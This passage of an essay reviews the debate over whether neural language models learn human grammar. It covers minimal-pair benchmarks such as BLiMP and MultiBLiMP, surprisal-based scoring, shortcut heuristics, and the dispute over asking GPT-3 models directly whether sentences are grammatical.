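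Chomsky's conclusion was right all the same, and Futrell and Mahowald illustrate it. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. A grammar that accepted every sentence above some probability threshold would get at least one of these two wrong, wherever the threshold was set.

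Katzir argues that people can tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one and that language models cannot. He asked ChatGPT whether "are" or "destroys" better continues "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", which is common but ungrammatical here because there is only one duck. "Destroys" is an odd continuation, but it is grammatical.

Empiricists reply that many things besides grammar affect a sentence's probability, including its length, how common its words are and how plausible it is. Researchers can keep these constant by comparing nearly identical sentences. Psychologists take the same care with people, whose judgments also respond to plausibility and word frequency. Katzir deliberately used two words that differ in many ways, because people can ignore the differences that do not matter. Another weakness of his test is that he asked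 the model for a verdict, and its answer to a question about grammar may not reflect the knowledge it uses to produce sentences.

This objection somewhat weakens the strong claim. Piantadosi answers the problem of negative evidence by arguing that training lowers the probability of forms people never use. But training also leaves rare, correct sentences with very low probabilities, so a learner cannot conclude from low probability alone that a form is impossible. The limited claim requires only that the network has the knowledge in some form. Probability is one way to look for that knowledge, so for this claim the objection is a warning about how to run the tests.

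### A learner that could learn anything

Human languages are alike in ways that communication does not obviously require. Katzir gives several examples:

- English speakers can say "The singer that Ann heard and that Bill will write about has left". The singer is understood after "heard" and again after "about", and both parts need such an empty position. Many languages have this constraint, and no known language has the opposite one.
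- "With a hammer" cannot answer the question "How did you know the man who broke the window?" The same is true in every language in which linguists have tested it.
- No known language has a word like the invented "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. There is nothing odd about the meaning itself, which English expresses with the verb "outnumber".

Nativists explain such patterns by the limits on what a child can learn. A learner without those limits cannot explain the patterns, and Chomsky and colleagues say that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, their success with English reveals little about English, just as Ptolemy's circles revealed little about the planets because they can approximate any path. Mandal and Sengupta make the same point in *Beyond Big Data* (The India Forum, 2026).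 They accept that models can sometimes approximate grammatical structure, but ask whether structure limits what the models can learn.

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) makes a related argument from the networks' success. The networks also learn to write computer code, which certainly has a grammar, because the designers of each programming language wrote one. If learning English without a built-in grammar showed that English has no phrase structure, learning code would show that code has none either, which is absurd. This argument effectively answers anyone who infers from a model's fluency that grammatical rules do not exist. It also supports the limited claim, because a network has learned to produce a language with a known grammar that nobody built into it.

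Kodner and colleagues make the case mathematically. Learning theory describes a trade-off between the range of languages a learner can learn, the kinds of data it can learn from, and the time and data it needs. No learner can master every computable language from every kind of representative data with feasible resources. Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner seems to be an exception, but it has unlimited computing power and needs to succeed only on data generated by a certain kind of computable process. Kodner and colleagues conclude that if a network ever learns from a child's share of data, it will be because its design favours some languages over others. They add that not knowing a network's biases doesn't mean it has none, and ask what those biases could be if not some form of universal grammar.

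The last step goes too far, because the mathematics does not show that the biases have to be specific to language.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that networks do not learn all languages equally easily. Some experiments have found that they learn English more easily than artificially altered versions of it, although nativists dispute what these experiments show. Futrell and Mahowald also think that languages may be alike because people use them under similar pressures. Words that predict each other tend to stand close together, so English speakers say "big brown box" and not "brown big box", because boxes are often brown. Hahn and colleagues (2020) used a computer to search for grammars that make sentences easy to analyse and each word easy to predict. The resulting grammars reproduced some of the word-order patterns found across the world's languages. However, word order is a favourable case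 for this kind of explanation. These results do not explain why no language has a word like "gleeb", and Katzir says that none of the work Piantadosi cites explains patterns of this sort without the biases that linguists propose.

This weakens the strong claim, because a theory of language should explain what languages have in common. It has little effect on the limited claim, which is about how children learn. But universal grammar was meant to explain both learning and the similarities between languages, so a nativist who lost the argument about learning could still appeal to the similarities.

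### Nativists who find a use for the models

Bolhuis and colleagues reject every argument for using language models to study human language. Other linguists in the generative tradition are more accommodating. In *No*, Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025) accept that very large models are useful tools and deny only that they are comparable to linguistic theories.

Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, agrees that the models do not refute generative grammar but thinks that many critics have attacked the wrong thing. Generative linguists distinguish an adult's grammar from the language acquisition device, the innate capacity that let the child acquire that grammar. Chesi compares the device to a network's architecture, the design that engineers fix before training. On this view, an architecture can express a theory of what a learner brings to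 the task, even if nobody can extract a grammar from the trained model. This could suit both sides, because researchers can build and train an architecture, unlike a proposal on paper.

Katzir, with Lan and Chemla, instead uses language models to measure how much evidence a body of text contains for a grammatical rule. He blames some of the networks' failures on the way engineers train them, and is not opposed to machine learning itself. He gave ChatGPT seven strings such as "aabbbccddd", in which there are as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. It missed both regularities and proposed strings that also contained e's. He and his colleagues also trained networks to find the shortest description of their data. These networks solved similar patterns perfectly, while networks trained in the usual way did not.

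### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree about whether a theory of language should mainly aim to predict or to explain, which no experiment can decide. Four other disagreements are about facts.

1. **Do the models have the knowledge?** Neural networks are notorious for shortcuts. Kodner and colleagues cite networks that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs but were relying on rulers and surgical ink marks in the pictures. Empiricists have to show that the models' success with grammar is not of this kind.

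2. **Is the knowledge in their internal workings?** Dupre's objection stands unless researchers find that a network represents grammatical structure and uses it to choose its words. Even a positive finding will leave room for argument about how closely the structure has to match the one in a linguist's theory.

3. **Was the text comparable to a child's experience?** The amount is the obvious difference, but the form matters too. Mandal and Sengupta point out that a model receives text already divided into units, while an infant hears continuous sound, often with more silence inside a word like "captain" than between two words. Children also see and hear what people are talking about, which looks like an advantage over a model that only reads. Dupre cautions that extra information helps only a learner who can make use of it, and otherwise adds to the possibilities that the child has to sort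 through.

4. **Was the learner neutral?** Dupre notices a tension here for empiricists. To show that the models are relevant to human language, they want the networks to find human languages easier than impossible ones. To refute nativism, they need networks without the biases that nativists attribute to children. They can have both only if the preference for human languages comes from general constraints on finding and compressing patterns.

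## Testing models with pairs of sentences

Most of the evidence that language models have learned grammar comes from tests on minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ in a single grammatical feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A model that has learned verb agreement should give the first sentence the higher probability. Researchers run thousands of pairs through a model and report how often the acceptable sentence gets the higher probability.

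### How to score a pair

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Build the pair.** The two sentences should have the same length and share every word except the ones that carry the contrast.
2. **Compute each sentence's probability.** This is the product of its next-word probabilities: P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2), and so on to the end.
3. **Convert to surprisal.** This is the negative logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.
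4. **Compare.** The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal.
5. **Count.** The score is the percentage of pairs the model passes. Random guessing gives 50%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.04 and "is" a probability of 0.01. Both are low because many other words could come next, such as "were" or "in". The surprisal is 4.64 bits for "are" and 6.64 bits for "is", and the 2-bit gap corresponds to a fourfold difference in probability. The first five words are the same in both sentences, so they add the same amount to each total. If they add 30 bits, the totals through the verb are 34.64 and 36.64, and the model passes because the grammatical sentence has the lower total.

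The words after the verb can complicate this comparison. "Are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", so a model might assign a higher probability to "The cats are numerous" even if it did not rate "are" as more likely than "is" after "the cats". Some researchers therefore compare only the probabilities of the critical word. That does not work for every contrast. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that (roughly) must occur in the scope of a negative. The sentences differ at the first word, but the error appears only at the fourth, so researchers have to compare whole sentences for such pairs.

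### Why researchers compare pairs

Length and word frequency also affect a sentence's probability, so researchers cannot simply choose a cutoff and call every sentence above it grammatical. Marvin and Linzen (2018) point out in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that no such cutoff can exist, because a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences. The probabilities of all sentences add up to at most one, so only a finite number can lie above any cutoff, and the other grammatical sentences fall below it. In a good minimal pair, length and vocabulary affect both sentences almost equally, so the remaining difference should come from the grammar.

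### Agreement with a distant subject

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, started this line of work with verb agreement. Agreement is a useful test because a verb agrees with its subject, which may not be the nearest noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular noun "cabinet" comes between the plural subject "keys" and its verb. Psychologists call such a noun an attractor because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake.

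They collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and first trained a small LSTM on 9% of them, only to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. It got only 0.83% of the test sentences wrong, but most sentences are easy because the subject is close to its verb, and a network that received only the common nouns in each sentence got just 4.2% wrong. With four attractors between the subject and verb, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%, while the network that received only nouns did worse than chance.

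That LSTM was given the correct answers during training, but children are not. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, it got 6.78% of the sentences wrong and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A Google language model with about a billion parameters got 28.5% of sentences with one attractor wrong, hardly better than the small model's 32.6%. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement.

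Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues overturned this conclusion less than two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTMs to predict words in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, using about 90 million words of Wikipedia for each language, and tuned the training settings much more carefully than the earlier study had. On the 2016 sentences, their English model did nearly as well as the network that had been trained with the correct answers.

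They also addressed a weakness in the earlier test. In "Dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can choose the plural verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To remove such clues, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same type and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentence is meaningless, but "finds" still has to agree with "stays". At least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

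The LSTM chose the right form 92.1% of the time for the original Italian sentences and 85.5% for the nonsense versions. Italian speakers scored 94.5% and 88.4%. In English the LSTM scored 81.0% and 74.1%, though the English test had only 41 original sentences. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, scored 52.8% on the Italian nonsense sentences and 43.4% on the English ones. The results on nonsense sentences are some of the best early evidence that a network can learn agreement from text without relying on meaning or familiar word sequences.

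Marvin and Linzen then showed that this success depended on the type of sentence. They made about 350,000 pairs by filling templates, such as "the" followed by a noun and a verb, with words from lists. Their LSTM had the same design and training text as Gulordava and colleagues' English model. It scored 94% on simple pairs like "The author laughs/laugh" and 99% on "The bankers knew the officer smiles/smile". It scored only 57% on "The farmer near the parents smiles/smile", where people scored 85%, and 50% when a relative clause like "that the parents love" separated the subject from its verb.

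In the sentences on which the LSTM did well, the verb agrees with the nearest noun. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would score 50% on the other sentences, because in half of those pairs the two nouns are both singular or both plural. The LSTM did not follow this rule consistently, since in the pairs with the relative clause it was wrong half the time even when both nouns were plural. But its results fit a mixture of rough heuristics better than knowledge of what a subject is. Its accuracy also varied with the vocabulary. In simple sentences it was always right about "is" and "are" but got "swims" right only 60% of the time.

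The pairs with "ever" revealed a flaw in the method. The LSTM scored 40%, worse than guessing, on pairs like "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". It did seem to give "ever" a lower probability after "most students", but "most students" is a more common opening than "no students", and this outweighed the difference at "ever". Marvin and Linzen accepted that these pairs were not well matched.

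### BLiMP

*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), has become the standard set of minimal pairs for English. It has 67 groups of 1,000 pairs each, covering 12 areas of grammar. Linguists wrote a template for each group, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words, with constraints to keep the sentences sensible. Some odd sentences still got through, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in such a pair are equally odd.

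To check the pairs, 20 people judged five from each group. The majority chose the intended sentence 96.4% of the time, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time on average. The table below shows the percentage of pairs answered correctly, with 88.6% as the human score. The GPT-2 model in the table is the version with 774 million parameters.

| Area of grammar | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
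| All 12 areas | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Reflexives ("Many girls insulted themselves/herself") | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject and verb ("These casseroles disgust/disgusts Kayla") | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Verbs and their objects ("Rose wasn't disturbing/boasting Mark") | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Negative polarity items ("The truck has clearly/ever tipped over") | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
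| Quantifiers ("No boy knew fewer than/at most six guys") | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands ("Which bikes is John fixing?/Which is John fixing bikes?") | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

The models did best where the form of one word has to match another word. They did worst on islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of in English, and on contrasts that depend on meaning, such as those with quantifiers.

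GPT-2's lead probably came from having more training text, about 8 billion words and word pieces against the LSTM's 83 million. Versions of GPT-2 with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters all scored about the same. Warstadt and colleagues also retrained the LSTM on smaller and smaller samples, and calculated from the trend that it would need more than 10²⁰ words to match people on negative polarity items and islands. Extrapolating this far is risky, because GPT-2 had already closed most of the gap on negative polarity items with about a hundred times the LSTM's text, although it is a different kind of network.

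### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The test requires the probability a model gives each word, not just its answers, so recent studies mostly use models that anyone can download. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested 42 of them on 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all on agreement in number, person or gender. A program made the pairs by finding sentences with the right structure in collections where linguists had marked the subject and the verb, then swapping the verb for a form that did not agree.

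First they had to check that the swap produced an error. In Dutch, plural subjects have plural verbs 99% of the time. In Turkish, plural subjects go with singular verbs in about 84% of cases when the subject comes first, and both forms are correct. A pair built on the Turkish plural would have penalised models for preferring a correct sentence. The program therefore counted how often subjects and verbs matched in each language and dropped the types of agreement that were optional.

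The best two models, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. In English they scored 99.0% and 98.6%, so agreement is close to solved there. In the 60% of languages with the smallest share of web text, they scored only 81.1% and 78.3%.

Two other findings bear on the innateness debate. Base models did better than the chat versions developers made by training them further. For example, Gemma 3 scored 90.2% as a base model and 85.8% as a chat model. Human ratings are a possible source of negative evidence, but they cannot explain the models' success with agreement if base models do better without them. The amount of training text also mattered less than the best-known models suggest. Small models with 125 million parameters, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in a single language, beat the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama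 3 in 39 of 70 languages and lost in 7. A gigabyte is nearly 200 million words of English, about twice the upper estimate for what a child hears by puberty.

Agreement is one of the easier parts of grammar. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" and notes that models have scored as low as 17% on Japanese pairs with links between distant words. A score far below 50% means the models consistently prefer the wrong sentence. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests negative polarity items and similar words in many languages. In Dutch, six models averaged 87.9% on these pairs and 96.3% on MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs.

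An average can also hide very poor performance in one area of grammar. On *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of sentence pairs in Quebec French, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 matched or beat the human participants in 15 of 20 areas. In another area, it scored 30%, while people scored 84%.

Overall accuracy on English minimal pairs has risen less than accuracy on agreement. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, report that the smallest GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B were both right on about 80% of pairs. Their English material includes deliberately implausible sentences, so this figure is not directly comparable with a BLiMP score. It still shows that the open models of 2024 had not mastered minimal pairs.

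### Passing without grammar

A model can pass a grammar test by using a shortcut, so researchers should also run a simple model on the same test. They have not always done so.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, examined a related kind of test. Prasad and colleagues had briefly trained an LSTM on 20 sentences of one type, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers". Its surprisal then fell more for new sentences of that type than for others, such as "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers". They took this as a sign that the LSTM represented the structure of relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta found the same pattern in six of seven sentence types with an n-gram model that used at most four words at a time, and again in six of seven with an LSTM trained on sentences with their words in random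 order. The effects were smaller than in the original study, but Prasad and colleagues had not specified how large an effect had to be to count as evidence.

Templates make this kind of shortcut likely. Every sentence from a template has nearly the same structure, so word pairs like "that the" can identify the type.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, looked for shortcuts in BLiMP. In four of its six groups on subject-verb agreement, the verb directly follows its subject. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. So a model could pass all six by matching the verb to the first noun, without identifying the subject. They wrote one simple rule for each of the 67 groups, using only the order of words or the presence of a particular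 word. The rules averaged 84.35% accuracy, more than GPT-2, and 14 of them were always right. On Zorro, a similar set with simpler vocabulary for models trained on speech to children, the rules averaged 93.97%. A program can solve one Zorro group, which tests a kind of island, by picking the sentence whose third-last word is "the".

These results are strong evidence against treating a total score as a measure of grammatical knowledge, but weaker evidence that the models use such shortcuts. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote their rules after they had seen the pairs and knew which sentences were right, and a language model has neither advantage. A 5-gram model is a fairer comparison because it also learns from text, and it scored only 61.2% on BLiMP after training on 3.1 billion words. GPT-2 must have learned something beyond short word sequences. The scores don't show whether it learned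 a rule about subjects or something cruder, such as a preference for the first noun. A test can distinguish these only if it includes both sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first noun gives the wrong answer, and sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles", where the nearest noun gives the wrong answer.

Warstadt and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own pairs, some of which contrast "that" with a question word. Models mostly chose the correct "Brett knew that many waiters find coins" over "Brett knew what many waiters find coins". But they also tended to choose the incorrect "Brett knew that many waiters find" over "Brett knew what many waiters find". A model that preferred "that" regardless of the rest of the sentence would make the same choices. Anyone who looked only at the first kind of pair would conclude that the models knew the rule.

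Another problem is that some pairs are faulty. Some researchers use language models to find these pairs, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that the models miss most of the pairs that people reject. The pairs they flag tend to be ones that language models get wrong, so removing them raises scores even though no model has improved.

### What a difference in probability measures

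Critics such as Leivada and colleagues object to the method as a whole. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison, they argue, already differs from people. They also argue that if probability reflected grammar, some cutoff should separate good sentences from bad ones.

Hu and colleagues reply with a formal account of where a sentence's probability comes from. They assume that a writer first has a message in mind and then expresses it, usually grammatically but occasionally with an error. The probability of a sentence s is then:

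P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over every message m and both values of g

P(m) is the probability that somebody wants to convey the message m. The variable g is 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 if there is an error, and P(g | m) is the probability of each. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the sentence s. They assume that each message has only one grammatical form, that errors are rare (with a small probability ε), and that an error usually produces something close to the correct sentence. For a minimal pair, the formula then reduces to two approximations:

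log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

A corrects for the number of different errors a writer could have made and for the other messages the faulty sentence might have been meant to convey, and it is treated as constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m), so the difference within a pair measures how much the error lowers the sentence's probability, however strange the message is. If the error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable, the ungrammatical version has about 10 bits more surprisal, whether the sentence is about shopping or glaciers.

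Sentences that do not form a minimal pair have different messages, and the message can affect a model's probabilities more than the grammar does. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Badly built pairs have the same problem. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a model may assign the second a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

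Hu and colleagues tested three predictions of this account on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese:

- *The two sentences in a pair should have related probabilities*, since they share a message. They did, and the link was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings differed more.
- *Where people see a larger difference within a pair, models should too.* This held in both languages. The link should also weaken as the meanings move apart, which happened in English but not clearly in Chinese.
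- *Probability should separate unpaired sentences badly.* They put all the English sentences together and measured how often a random grammatical sentence would score higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. No model got above 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

Critics use the last result as evidence against the models, but here it follows from the paper's assumptions. A model could know the grammar perfectly and still have no usable cutoff, which answers the argument from cutoffs. The paper replies less conclusively to the complaint that people do not need a second sentence. It argues that researchers should fit a test to what they are testing, and should not judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. That justifies using pairs, but it does not answer Katzir's point that people can tell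 an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one. In a minimal-pair test, the researcher makes that separation for the model by holding the message constant.

The account also changes how to read some of the poor results. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested models on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, with eight versions of each sentence type that had the same structure but different words. Within a type, people's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations, while the neural models' ratings varied by 0.451 to 0.554. They took this to mean that the models do not judge sentences as people do. But changing the words changes the message, so even a model with perfect grammar would give these sentences different probabilities. Hu and colleagues add that loosely matched pairs, including those in this study, can make models look less competent than they are.

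However, the formula does not rule out shortcuts, because it describes any model that has accurately learned how likely sentences are, by whatever means. A model that lowered the probability of "The keys to the cabinet is" because it had learned to make the verb agree with the first noun would show the same difference in surprisal as one that had identified the subject.

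## Asking GPT-3 whether a sentence is grammatical

Linguists find out what speakers know about grammar mainly by asking native speakers, whom they call informants, whether a sentence sounds right. Once GPT-3 could answer questions, researchers could treat it as an informant too, without measuring any probabilities. The models did badly in the first systematic test of this kind, and the debate that followed was largely about whether the models or the question was at fault.

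### A test with 2,400 verdicts

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. They wrote five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each of eight areas of grammar, including negative polarity items, the order of adjectives and centre embedding (a clause in the middle of another clause). The prompt was "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked each model about each of the 80 sentences ten times, for 2,400 answers in total. They also recruited 80 native speakers, who answered the same question with "correct" or "not correct". Each speaker judged the ten sentences from one area, ten times per sentence.

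The three models were right 57.2% of the time overall, with individual scores between 55.6% and 59.0%. Guessing or always answering "yes" would give 50%. The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, and text-davinci-003 did so 89.1% of the time. It accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences but rejected fewer than one in five of the ungrammatical ones. None of the models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences, where people did far better.

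The models also changed their answers about one time in five, on average, when given the same sentence again. When text-davinci-002 judged ungrammatical sentences, one answer did not help to predict the next. People became more accurate and more consistent as the sentences were repeated, but the models did not.

Some instability should be expected, because these systems pick each word partly at random by default. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% will answer "no" about four times in ten. To test whether this randomness caused the errors, Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence. The errors remained, and the share of "yes" answers rose to 85.0%.

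They concluded that these models could not serve as theories of human language. They added that the models still failed to recognise errors even though OpenAI had trained them on human feedback, a source of negative evidence that children lack.

They expected critics to object that the models had not understood the question, and gave two replies. The first was that ChatGPT displays a warning when it cannot carry out a request, and it had displayed none. This reply is weak, because a language model can produce a fluent "yes" without having processed the question properly. The second was that if critics may dismiss every failed test as unsuitable, nobody can ever refute the claim that models have human-like language. It is fair to demand that the claim be testable, but critics can meet that demand by naming a better test and running it.

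### The same sentences as minimal pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, wrote a counterpart for each of the same 80 sentences to make minimal pairs, then compared the surprisal of the two sentences in each pair. Both davinci models preferred the grammatical sentence in all or nearly all pairs in seven of the eight areas.

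The exception was centre embedding. One of the ungrammatical sentences began "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and ended "was stolen later", with no verb for "the athlete". Adding "won" before "was stolen" repairs it. People find centre embedding hard too, and gave the expected answer only 47.1% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also found that the less surprising a sentence was to a model relative to its counterpart, the more people accepted it. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. This is weaker evidence of human-like judgment than it looks. Half of the sentences people judged were ungrammatical, so a model's scores would correlate with people's answers if it usually gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, even if it missed every finer difference in acceptability.

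They also questioned the answer key, which marked "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, although some participants accepted every such sentence. It also marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but people accepted sentences of that type 43% of the time. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's mistakes mostly to tiredness and distraction. Real differences between speakers better explain answers that fall into such clear groups.

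Finally, Hu and colleagues changed the prompt. The human participants had to choose between two keys, while the models could give any reply. When they told the models to respond with C or N, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two davinci models still performed near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not tested, scored higher than the human participants.

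### The rejoinder

The original team replied in Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), *Reply to Hu et al*, and at greater length in Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. Their main objection was that Hu et al. had applied a double standard, because only the models had the advantage of being scored on pairs of sentences. They therefore measured the surprisal of each sentence by itself and looked for the cutoff that best separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the models' answers to the direct question. For 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the best cutoffs classified 55% to 61% correctly, both on these sentences and on BLiMP.

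These figures show that a sentence's raw probability cannot be read as a judgment of whether it is grammatical. Speakers can judge a single sentence, but nobody had yet got the davinci models to do so reliably. The figures do not show that the models lack the grammar, because on the account that Hu, Wilcox and colleagues gave in 2025, even perfect grammar would not produce a usable cutoff.

Their other objections concern the later prompt experiment:

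- *Stray replies.* Some answers ignored the instruction to respond with C or N. Hu and colleagues left out "The teacher is going to teach a lesson on the Civil War" and counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct C. If both are errors, people were more accurate than the two davinci models. This changes little, because Hu and colleagues had already reported that those models were near chance.
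- *Leaked test sentences.* The 80 sentences were online, and people were discussing them on social media, before GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 took the test. The models may have trained on them. Outsiders cannot check this, and OpenAI had by then stopped releasing the word probabilities of most of its models, so nobody could run the minimal-pair test on them either.
- *What "human-like" means.* A model that outperforms people is not behaving as people do.

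Leivada and colleagues also say they never claimed that models cannot form linguistic generalisations. This is only partly fair, because their 2023 article said the more straightforward explanation of the results was that the models "have learned neither the relevant rules of grammar" nor the meanings of words. The minimal-pair results are evidence against that explanation, but the narrower claim that these three models did not judge sentences as people do still holds.

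### Why the two measures come apart

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, explain how a model can pass one test and fail the other. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote those words, ask the model which word should come next, and compare the same two probabilities after the question. The results would be identical if the model could report its own predictions perfectly, but training does not guarantee this. To answer the question, the model must have learned the generalisation about agreement, apply it to a quoted sentence, and report the result. The question "Is this sentence grammatically correct?" requires even more, because the model must also have learned what "grammatically correct" means.

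They compared the two methods in six models, including both davinci models from the dispute, on four tasks:

1. predicting the last word of a sentence
2. choosing the more plausible of two words, as in "The archer released the arrow/interview"
3. judging a single sentence as good or bad English
4. choosing the better of two sentences

The last two tasks used 735 minimal pairs. Measuring probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when shown both sentences than when shown one. The further a task was from predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammar. Their prompts included no worked examples, so they may have underestimated how well asking can work.

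They suggest that the difference gives language models something like competence and performance, with the probabilities showing what the model has learned and the answers showing how well it can use that knowledge. Katzir had argued that no such distinction applies to models. But nativists rely on the distinction themselves when they dismiss a child's muddled questions as slips, so they cannot easily reject it for models on principle. An empiricist who uses it to excuse a model's failure still needs independent evidence that the model has the knowledge. The minimal pairs provide some, though a model could also pass them by using a good shortcut instead of a grammatical rule.

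The bias towards "yes" also seems to come from the form of the question. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Bhatt and Ivanova asked 16 open models from four families questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", half of which had the answer "yes". With no instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions, but three of the four leaned towards "no" on another. Adding an instruction and two examples could also reverse the bias. Shifting the probabilities of "yes" and "no" by a fixed amount, estimated from other questions of the same type, almost removed the bias and usually raised accuracy a little.

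Bias explains only part of the failure. Dentella and colleagues calculated d′, which measures how well a judge tells two kinds of item apart, regardless of any lean towards one answer. A score of zero means the judge cannot tell them apart, and the models averaged only 0.63. Text-davinci-003 stayed near chance even after the change of prompt had removed its bias. The davinci models assigned different probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but could not use this difference to answer when asked whether a sentence was grammatical.

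### Eight examples

Worked examples made a large difference. Mahowald (2023), in *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments*, gave text-davinci-002 eight sentences labelled "good" or "bad", followed by the sentence to be judged. The rating was the probability the model assigned to "good" as the next word. Some examples were strange but grammatical, such as "Malevolent floral candy is delicious", to keep the model from treating every improbable sentence as an error.

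Mahowald first tested this prompt on CoLA, a collection of 10,657 sentences that linguists had labelled as acceptable or not. The model agreed with the labels on 84% of the sentences he used. Its Matthews correlation, which gives no credit for always choosing the more common label, was 0.63, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Human annotators reach 86% and a correlation of about 0.70. The result calls for some caution because Mahowald chose the prompt by trial and error, and the model had probably read some of the linguistics publications the CoLA sentences come from. Still, it partly addresses the complaint about double standards, since the model judged each sentence by itself. It is also evidence against Katzir's claim that language models cannot tell unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones.

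The table shows how much the result for the same two models depends on the method.

| Method | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about one sentence (Dentella and colleagues) | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| Same question, answer C or N (Hu and colleagues) | near chance | near chance |
| Best surprisal cutoff for single sentences (Leivada and colleagues) | 60% | 58% |
| Surprisal within matched pairs (Hu and colleagues) | at or near 100% in seven of eight areas | at or near 100% in seven of eight areas |
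| Eight examples, then one sentence (Mahowald) | 84%, on different sentences | not tested |

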